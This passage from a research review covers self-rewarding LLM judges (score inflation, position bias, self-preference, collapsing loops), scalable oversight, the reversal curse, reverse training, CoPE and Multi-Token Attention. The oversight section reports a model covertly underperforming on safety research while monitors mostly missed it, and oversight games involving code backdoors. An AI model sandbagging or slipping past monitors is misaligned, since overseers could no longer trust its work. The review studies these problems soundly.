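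The meta-judge's contribution is less clear. The Self-Rewarding model in the table, which had length control but no meta-judge, trailed by 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. Nearly all of that gap appeared in the fourth round, since the two methods were only 0.6 points apart after the third. The team also used stronger length control for Meta-Rewarding, although a higher ρ raised the Self-Rewarding model's score only to 35.8. On Arena-Hard, the final difference was 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each score, and the model without a meta-judge had been slightly ahead after the third round. Meta-Rewarding gained 8.5 points on Arena-Hard, but 3.6 of them came from the human-ranked examples, before any self-judging.

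GPT-4, which misgraded critiques in the Shepherd study, judged the answers on both benchmarks. The results therefore show that GPT-4 rated the later answers higher, which is useful evidence but does not establish that people preferred them.

The judging results are weaker. The model's agreement with GPT-4 rose by 1.5 points, or two or three of the 170 pairs GPT-4 had labelled. Its agreement with people peaked in round two and then fell back to almost exactly where it started. The first version of the paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), includes a sentence acknowledging that this gain did not last, which the published version omits. The first version also suggests that the model's own answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test.

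Wu and colleagues got a better result when the judge chose the best and worst of seven answers from the seed model and GPT-4 checked the choice. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 55.8% to 64.5%. But the model without a meta-judge reached 64.4% by the fourth round, so the meta-judge seems to have sped up the improvement without increasing it.

### Inflated scores and position bias

The meta-judge quickly developed a bias toward higher scores. When two judgments scored the same answer differently, it initially preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time, rising to 98% one round later. A higher score is not in itself a sign of accuracy, because some answers deserve a low one.

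Training on these choices made the judge score more generously. Its average score for the same set of answers from the seed model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. Scores that bunch near the maximum make it harder to tell which answer is better. Wu and colleagues note that the judge partly offset this by starting to give fractional scores such as 4.75, although the instructions asked for whole numbers.

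Position bias grew as well. The judgment shown first won 44% of comparisons at the start and 68% a round later. When the two judgments had given the same score, its share rose from 48% to 88%. Comparing each pair in both orders keeps the bias from favouring either judgment, but a comparison decided by position doesn't show which judgment is more accurate.

The team trained the judge only in rounds one and two, and used only pairs of answers after that. They said position bias kept them from training the judge in a third round. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a model can keep improving its own judging over many rounds.

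### The claim about super alignment

Wu and colleagues still conclude that self-improvement without human feedback is "a promising direction for achieving super alignment", by which they mean aligning models more capable than people.

A serious argument for having a model judge its own work is that people cannot reliably rank answers they do not understand, and a reward model trained on their rankings inherits that limit. When a model judges itself, the judge's ability at least grows with the difficulty of the answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. They tested 11 models on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. The models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. The judge also doesn't need to be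 perfect if its mistakes are random, because they will tend to cancel out over thousands of preference pairs.

The argument fails when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives this answer when asked. Ten of its eleven judgments score the answer 5, and the other, which happens to mention Canberra, scores it 1. The scores vary a lot, so the program selects this answer to train the judge. The meta-judge has learned the same false claim and will probably prefer one of the ten wrong judgments. Training then makes the correct judgment less likely, even though the model's judging has improved by its own standard.

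A model that improves by its own standard has therefore only been shown to fit that standard better. Showing that the standard is right takes outside evidence. In this experiment, results measured by GPT-4's preferences mostly improved, but agreement with people ended at its starting level.

### Self-preference

Chen and colleagues measured how often models fail to reject their own mistakes. On mathematics problems where exactly one of two answers was correct, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right in 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were worse at recognising the ones they made. Writing out reasons before the verdict, as the judge in Meta-Rewarding does, reduced the problem substantially.

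Most of this apparent favouritism probably reflects judges' difficulty with the questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control that earlier studies lacked. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. In reruns of four earlier studies, that rate accounted for 90% of the apparent self-preference on average. When judges could not solve a question, they often chose a wrong answer, whichever model had written it.

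This finding raises a concern about self-rewarding. All seven candidate answers come from the same model, so a preference for its own writing cannot affect how it ranks them. But the model does need to recognise wrong answers to questions it gets wrong itself, and Roytburg and colleagues found judges unreliable on such questions.

Some favouritism may remain, and it varies widely. *UDA* (2025) reports that judges' bias when judging their own answers on Arena-Hard ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrate their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge showed some self-preference. Even the Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest, ranked their own higher than outside judges did. That could be favouritism, or they could have graded the answers using the same medical misconceptions that produced them.

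### Loops that stall or collapse

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested what happens when a self-rewarding model starts out as a poor judge. They ran the 2024 Self-Rewarding method on four small models, using questions about safety, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. After three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 89.9% to 92.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Size only partly explains the difference, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 finished above 96%.

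The two Llama models had started with similar answers but different judging ability. The larger one's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, against 71.8% for the smaller one. To test whether this mattered, the team corrupted some of the larger model's verdicts. Three rounds of training then raised its score by just 0.3 points when initial agreement was 80.6%, and lowered it by 13.3 points when initial agreement was 72.1%. The level of agreement below which training does harm depends on the model and the task, so these figures don't give a general safety threshold. They also rely on the assumption that GPT-5's verdicts are correct.

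Another experiment bears directly on the case for Meta-Rewarding. Two runs began with the same corrupted verdicts, at 72.1% agreement, and the same first update. Over the next two rounds, answer quality fell by another 0.1 points in the run where the judge was then frozen, and by another 12.8 points in the run where the judge kept changing with the model. Freezing a judge limits how much a model can improve, but also limits the damage when the judge is wrong. Zhu and colleagues did not test a meta-judge, which might catch some of these errors or, if it shares them, make them worse.

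Other failures are less dramatic. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has learned what it can from its own data, further training amounts to self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate itself. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes models that improve at a task and then get worse at it as training continues. It also cites an earlier case in which reasoning models were trained on the answers their own attempts agreed on. After prolonged training, they ignored the question and gave a fixed template answer, so their attempts agreed but were useless. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, identifies the verifier as the common bottleneck and notes that scores can rise while accuracy stays the same. The judge in Meta-Rewarding showed an early form of this when it gave higher scores to unchanged answers.

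### Using a different judge

The most capable model can be judged by another model instead of by itself, but that judge will be weaker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player about 91% of the points, the overseer's estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in three other games, one of which involved backdoors in code. All four rates fell further as the systems got stronger.

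Debate also looks useful for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a weaker judge that sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument about it. The critic gives the judge information it might not have found alone, although critics sometimes invent flaws. A separate judge may also make different mistakes from the model it assesses. Self-judging lacks this advantage, but the judge is as capable as the model it assesses. Separate monitoring can still fail. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors mostly missed a model doing worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

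*DUAL RM* (2026) still rewards a judge, but uses a separate model to check its work. The judge writes criteria for a good answer and revises the answer to meet them. A separate reward model then measures how much each criterion improved the answer. The judge's reward depends on that improvement, not on whether a copy of the judge rates its reasoning as sound. The method is only as reliable as the reward model, but that model can score an answer differently than the judge would.

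Jason Weston, a co-author of both Meta papers, has since argued for keeping people involved. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and propose building AI systems that do research with people. They count self-rewarding among the methods that have made progress, but list the reliability of self-generated judgments as an open problem.

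## Failures caused by training order and attention

Golovneva is first author of three papers on simple failures in language models. The first is about the reversal curse, in which a model can recall a fact in only one direction. LLM judges may share these failures, since they are also language models.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as Daphne Barrington being the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then gave it a description and asked for the name. The largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description first, but never when they had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Using bigger models, adding paraphrases and including other facts in both orders didn't help.

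Models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies with what they learn in training. The problem also seemed to affect facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This second test is less conclusive because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 had seen, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals.

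The likely cause is that language models learn by predicting the next token. Training on the sentence "A is B" gives a model practice at producing B after A, but not A after B. Well-known facts appear online in both orders, which hides the problem, but many others appear only once or twice, even in a dataset the size of the internet.

### Reverse training

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. The model still processes text from left to right, so the reversed text is like a second language to it. The table shows the four kinds of reversal they tried, using a shortened example from the paper.

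| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Token reversal | iffer Pfe Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Word reversal | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Entity-preserving reversal | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise |
| Random segment reversal | York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / in Syracuse, New / born / Cruise was |

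The token row assumes that "Pfeiffer" is two tokens. Entity-preserving reversal uses a separate program to find names and keeps their words in order. Random segment reversal cuts the text at random points and puts a marker, shown here as a slash, between the pieces. The cuts change each time the model trains on the text, so a name that is split once, like New York here, can stay whole the next time.

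Names need to stay intact because questions contain them in the normal order. A model trained on word-reversed text learns what follows "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", but a user will ask about Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The same problem arises when the name is the answer, because the model has to write "Mary" first but has learned to start with "Pfeiffer".

The team tested this on an artificial task with sentences such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42", in which the names are made of random code words. The training data included every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse, and the test asked for the reverse of the other half. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

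| Training | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Word reversal | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random segments, up to 3 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Random segments, up to 5 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Standard training failed completely, even though half of the pairs appeared in both directions and the rule is obvious. Reversing the order of random segments worked perfectly once the segments could be as long as the names.

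The results were almost as good when the team fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities. After standard training on sentences that put the name first, the model never produced the name from the description. Random-segment reversal, with segments of up to 25 tokens, raised accuracy to 99.0%, and entity-preserving reversal raised it to 89.7%. Producing a description from a name was harder. Accuracy was 4.0% with standard training, 6.0% with entity-preserving reversal and 70.0% with random-segment reversal. Entity-preserving reversal helps little here because it keeps only names intact and scrambles the rest of the description.

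Pre-training, in which a model learns from a large, general collection of text, was a more realistic test. The team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in both directions. They compared these with a standard model trained on the same trillion tokens (data-matched) and another trained on 2 trillion different tokens (compute-matched). Given a parent's name, the compute-matched model named the celebrity child on the first try 0.9% of the time. The best reverse-trained model did better but still failed on most questions. It was right 3.6% of the time on the first try and 10.4% of the time within ten tries. It was half as accurate as the compute-matched model at naming a celebrity's parent (0.8% against 1.6%). To save computation, this model used entity-preserving reversal for only 5% of its reversed text and word reversal for the rest.

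Reverse training also failed when the question gave only one detail about a person. The team trained models on biographies of invented people, each starting with the person's name. A model trained with random segments recalled the full name 99.8% of the time when given all six details from a biography, but never when given only the birth date. In reversed text the name comes after all the other details, so the model seems to learn the name from the combination of details rather than from each one.

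On standard benchmarks, the three reverse-trained models averaged between 47.6 and 48.8, compared with 47.5 for the data-matched model and 49.4 for the compute-matched model. The reverse-trained model that was best at naming celebrities from their parents had the lowest average of the three, only 0.1 above the data-matched model. Reverse training is therefore useful to a developer who is running out of text, but one with plenty of text would get better general results by training on more of it.

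### Later explanations and remedies

Several research groups have tried to fix the reversal curse without reversing text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) introduced BICO, a fine-tuning method that changes the training objective. The method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points on facts that put the name first, which suggests that next-token prediction is at least part of the cause.

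Training order may not be the whole cause of the reversal curse. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) argues that a model forms one internal representation of a person as the subject of a sentence and another of the same person as the answer, and fails to connect the two. When the researchers represented each entity as a single abstract concept, an ordinary transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) learned to reverse facts with no change to its training objective.

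Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added true but uninformative sentences to the training data, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". This raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on reversed questions about married couples from almost zero to about 50%. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work. Accuracy again depended on name length, and was close to 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

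Masked diffusion models suffer much less from the reversal curse. They start with blanks and fill them in, in any order, and they learn by recovering hidden words from the text on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this doesn't fully explain the advantage. Suppose the training text is "A is B". Hiding A teaches the model to fill in "___ is B", with the blank before B. The reversed question is "B is ___", with the blank after B, and the model has never practised that. For a model with one layer, they show that B's contribution to the right answer is a product:

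support for A = attention from the blank to B × strength of the stored link from B to A

Training on "___ is B" strengthens the stored link from B to A. In most modern designs, word order affects only attention, so the same link is available for "B is ___" as long as the blank still attends to B. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated. A left-to-right model trained on "A is B" instead strengthens the link from A to B, which does not help with the reversed question.

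The proof covers only one-layer models, but experiments with two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, fit the theory. After training only on facts that go from parent to child, they answered 48.3% and 50.0% of the reversed questions correctly. Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent left-to-right model, scored 99.0% in the trained direction and 3.0% in reverse. The theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "child of" is the inverse of "parent of", or how it avoids reversing statements that aren't reversible.

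A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store the fact and its reverse separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts by filling in hidden words. The internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. If the researchers never hid the first name in a sentence during training, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. These results fit the theory about diffusion models, in which the link from B to A is also separate from the link from A to B. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complex connection may exist. But if reverse training works the same way, it gives the model a second copy of each fact rather than a general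 understanding that facts can be reversed.

### The reversal curse in current models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They looked at facts that each model could complete when shown the original passage, which suggests that it had stored them. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason first narrowed the gap from about 9 points to 2. All but one of the models had some gap without reasoning.

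The gap is much smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments, probably in part because many Wikipedia facts appear elsewhere in the opposite order. The results for Qwen-3.5 show that the curse can still be almost total when a model has seen a fact in only one direction.

Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models know the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. However, models might be answering these questions using only the original direction. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model that sees Oasis among the options can recall where Oasis first played. A reasoning chain could help in the same way, by suggesting candidates for the model to check.

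### Contextual position encoding

Golovneva's next two first-author papers are about attention. Each token has a query vector, which represents the kind of information relevant to it, and a key vector, which represents the information it contains for matching with other tokens' queries. The model multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score, then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. This calculation doesn't depend on word order, so models need a position encoding, which adds information about where each token is.

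Absolute encodings count tokens from the start of the text, and relative encodings count back from the current token. The most widely used relative encoding, RoPE, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. The choice of encoding can also affect the reversal curse. In one of Jeon and colleagues' tests with a one-layer diffusion model, accuracy on reversed pairs was 11.5% with an absolute encoding, 43.1% with RoPE, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores according to distance.

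All of these methods count tokens, which is a poor way to find the previous sentence because a sentence can contain five tokens or fifty. In *Contextual Position Encoding*, Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Llama-2 70B two sentences from *Alice in Wonderland* and asked how many times "Alice" appears in the last one. The correct answer was zero, but GPT-4's was one and Llama-2 70B's was two.

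They also explain why a model can struggle to find the most recent token of a certain type. It has to favour both tokens of the right type and tokens that are closer. Suppose the right type adds 5 to a token's score and each step closer adds 0.5. If the most recent token of the right type is more than 10 steps back, the current token will outscore it despite being the wrong type.

Contextual position encoding (CoPE) lets the model choose what to count. For the current token *i*, it gives each earlier token *k* a gate between 0 and 1, based on the query of *i* and the key of *k*. The position of token *j* is the sum of the gates from *j* to *i*:

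gate(*i*, *k*) = sigmoid(query of *i* · key of *k*)

position(*i*, *j*) = gate(*i*, *j*) + gate(*i*, *j* + 1) + … + gate(*i*, *i*)

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the example text "Cats sleep. Dogs bark. Now", the current token is "Now" and gates open only at full stops.

| Token | Cats | sleep | . | Dogs | bark | . | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
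| Gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every token in the previous sentence has position 1, however long the sentence is. If all the gates were 1, CoPE would count tokens as usual. Gates often have values between 0 and 1, so positions can be fractional, and the model blends the vectors for the two nearest whole numbers. A position of 1.3 uses 70% of the vector for 1 and 30% of the vector for 2. Models run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, so one head can count sentences while another counts words.

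The team tested CoPE on three artificial tasks. In Flip-Flop, the model reads instructions to write, ignore or read a bit, and must recall the last bit written. In selective copying, it must copy a sequence without the blanks. In the counting task, it tracks variables that a program sets to zero and then increases. The table gives error rates in percent. The relative encoding is RoPE in the first two tasks and a simpler learned encoding in the third.

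| Task | Absolute | Relative | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Flop | 6.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Flip-Flop, longer gaps than in training | 21.7 | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| Selective copying | 16.9 | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Selective copying, twice as many blanks | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Counting, one variable | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Counting, five variables | 71.5 | 22.4 | 7.4 |

CoPE did best on every task, though its results on the longer Flip-Flop sequences got worse with some model settings.

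Transformers may not need CoPE to count. Golovneva and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Haviv and colleagues, which found that a transformer with no position encoding can work out positions by counting earlier tokens. In principle, it can also count tokens of one type. Suppose a head attends equally to 12 tokens, including one special start token and three instructions to add 1. The start token gets 1/12 of the attention and the instructions get 3/12, and later layers can divide the instructions' share by the start token's to get 3. This is easier than the team's task, where the count restarts whenever the program resets a variable, but it suggests that the high error rates reflect what small models learned from limited training rather than a hard limit on what transformers can do.

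CoPE's advantage was much smaller on ordinary text. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. On Wikipedia articles, CoPE scored 23.46, compared with 23.81 for a relative encoding, and combining the two gave 23.23. On code, CoPE scored 3.9, compared with 4.1 for RoPE. The models had about 124 million and 20 million parameters, respectively, so the results are weak evidence of how CoPE would perform in a large model.

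### Multi-Token Attention

A year later, in *Multi-Token Attention*, the same four researchers noted another limit of attention, which is that each attention score compares one query with one key (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2025). To find a sentence that mentions both Alice and a rabbit, a model has to encode both words in a single query vector. Alternatively, it could use one head to find "Alice" and another to find "rabbit", but standard attention cannot combine their weights to find where the two words occur together.

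They illustrate this with a puzzle. The model sees up to 50 blocks of random letters, followed by two question letters, and has to find the block that contains both. If the letters are "p" and "b", the answer might be "bjtpq". Many other blocks contain only one of the letters, so searching for either alone isn't enough.

Multi-Token Attention (MTA) adds a convolution, which replaces each attention score with a weighted sum of the scores around it:

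new score(*i*, *j*) = sum over nearby *a* and *b* of weight(*a*, *b*) × score(*i* − *a*, *j* − *b*)

Here *i* is the position of the query, *j* is the position of the key, and the model learns the weights. In the puzzle, the query for "p" matches every "p" and the query for "b" matches every "b". If each match scores 1 and all the weights are 1, the scores for both queries add up to 2 across the block "bjtpq" and 1 across a block with only one of the letters. MTA also lets pairs of heads combine their attention weights, for example by subtracting one head's weights from the other's.

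MTA made almost no errors on the puzzle. A standard transformer that had to output the whole block averaged a 31.2% error rate on blocks of eight letters. The standard deviation across three training runs was 50.3 points, so some runs must have gone far better than others. Standard attention can evidently solve the puzzle, but it doesn't reliably learn to. The team had chosen the convolution's size to suit the puzzle.

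They then trained models with 880 million parameters on 105 billion tokens of ordinary text. MTA reduced perplexity from 11.25 to 11.09 and raised the average score on nine standard benchmarks from 43.7 to 44.4. The Differential Transformer, a rival design that subtracts one set of attention weights from another, had a perplexity of 11.14 and an average score of 43.9.

The gains were larger on long texts. In one test, the team hid several facts, such as a "magic number" for San Francisco, in about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. With four hidden facts, the standard model found 41.1% of them, the Differential Transformer 73.8% and MTA 77.7%. A version of MTA without an extra normalisation step found 96.3%, although it was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. MTA also did well on BabiLong, which requires combining facts scattered through a long document, but every model did poorly on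 questions that needed three facts.

Training MTA used 59.1 GB of memory, compared with 17.5 GB for the standard model, and processed 11,500 tokens per second instead of 54,300. Much of the difference arises because MTA doesn't work with the optimised code that makes standard attention fast. The main comparison trained every model on the same amount of text, but at these speeds a standard model could train on almost five times as much in the same time, which might well erase MTA's small lead on ordinary benchmarks.

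CoPE has not replaced RoPE, which Jeon and colleagues described in 2026 as still the dominant relative encoding. Golovneva's team used RoPE in its MTA models. Desrochers, Wilson and Beauchesne also proposed a form of contextual position encoding in 2024, to reduce hallucinations. All the CoPE and MTA results above come from the team that designed both methods, and the largest model tested had 880 million parameters. Developers would need to see independent tests on larger models before they had a strong reason to adopt either design, and MTA would also need to be much faster.
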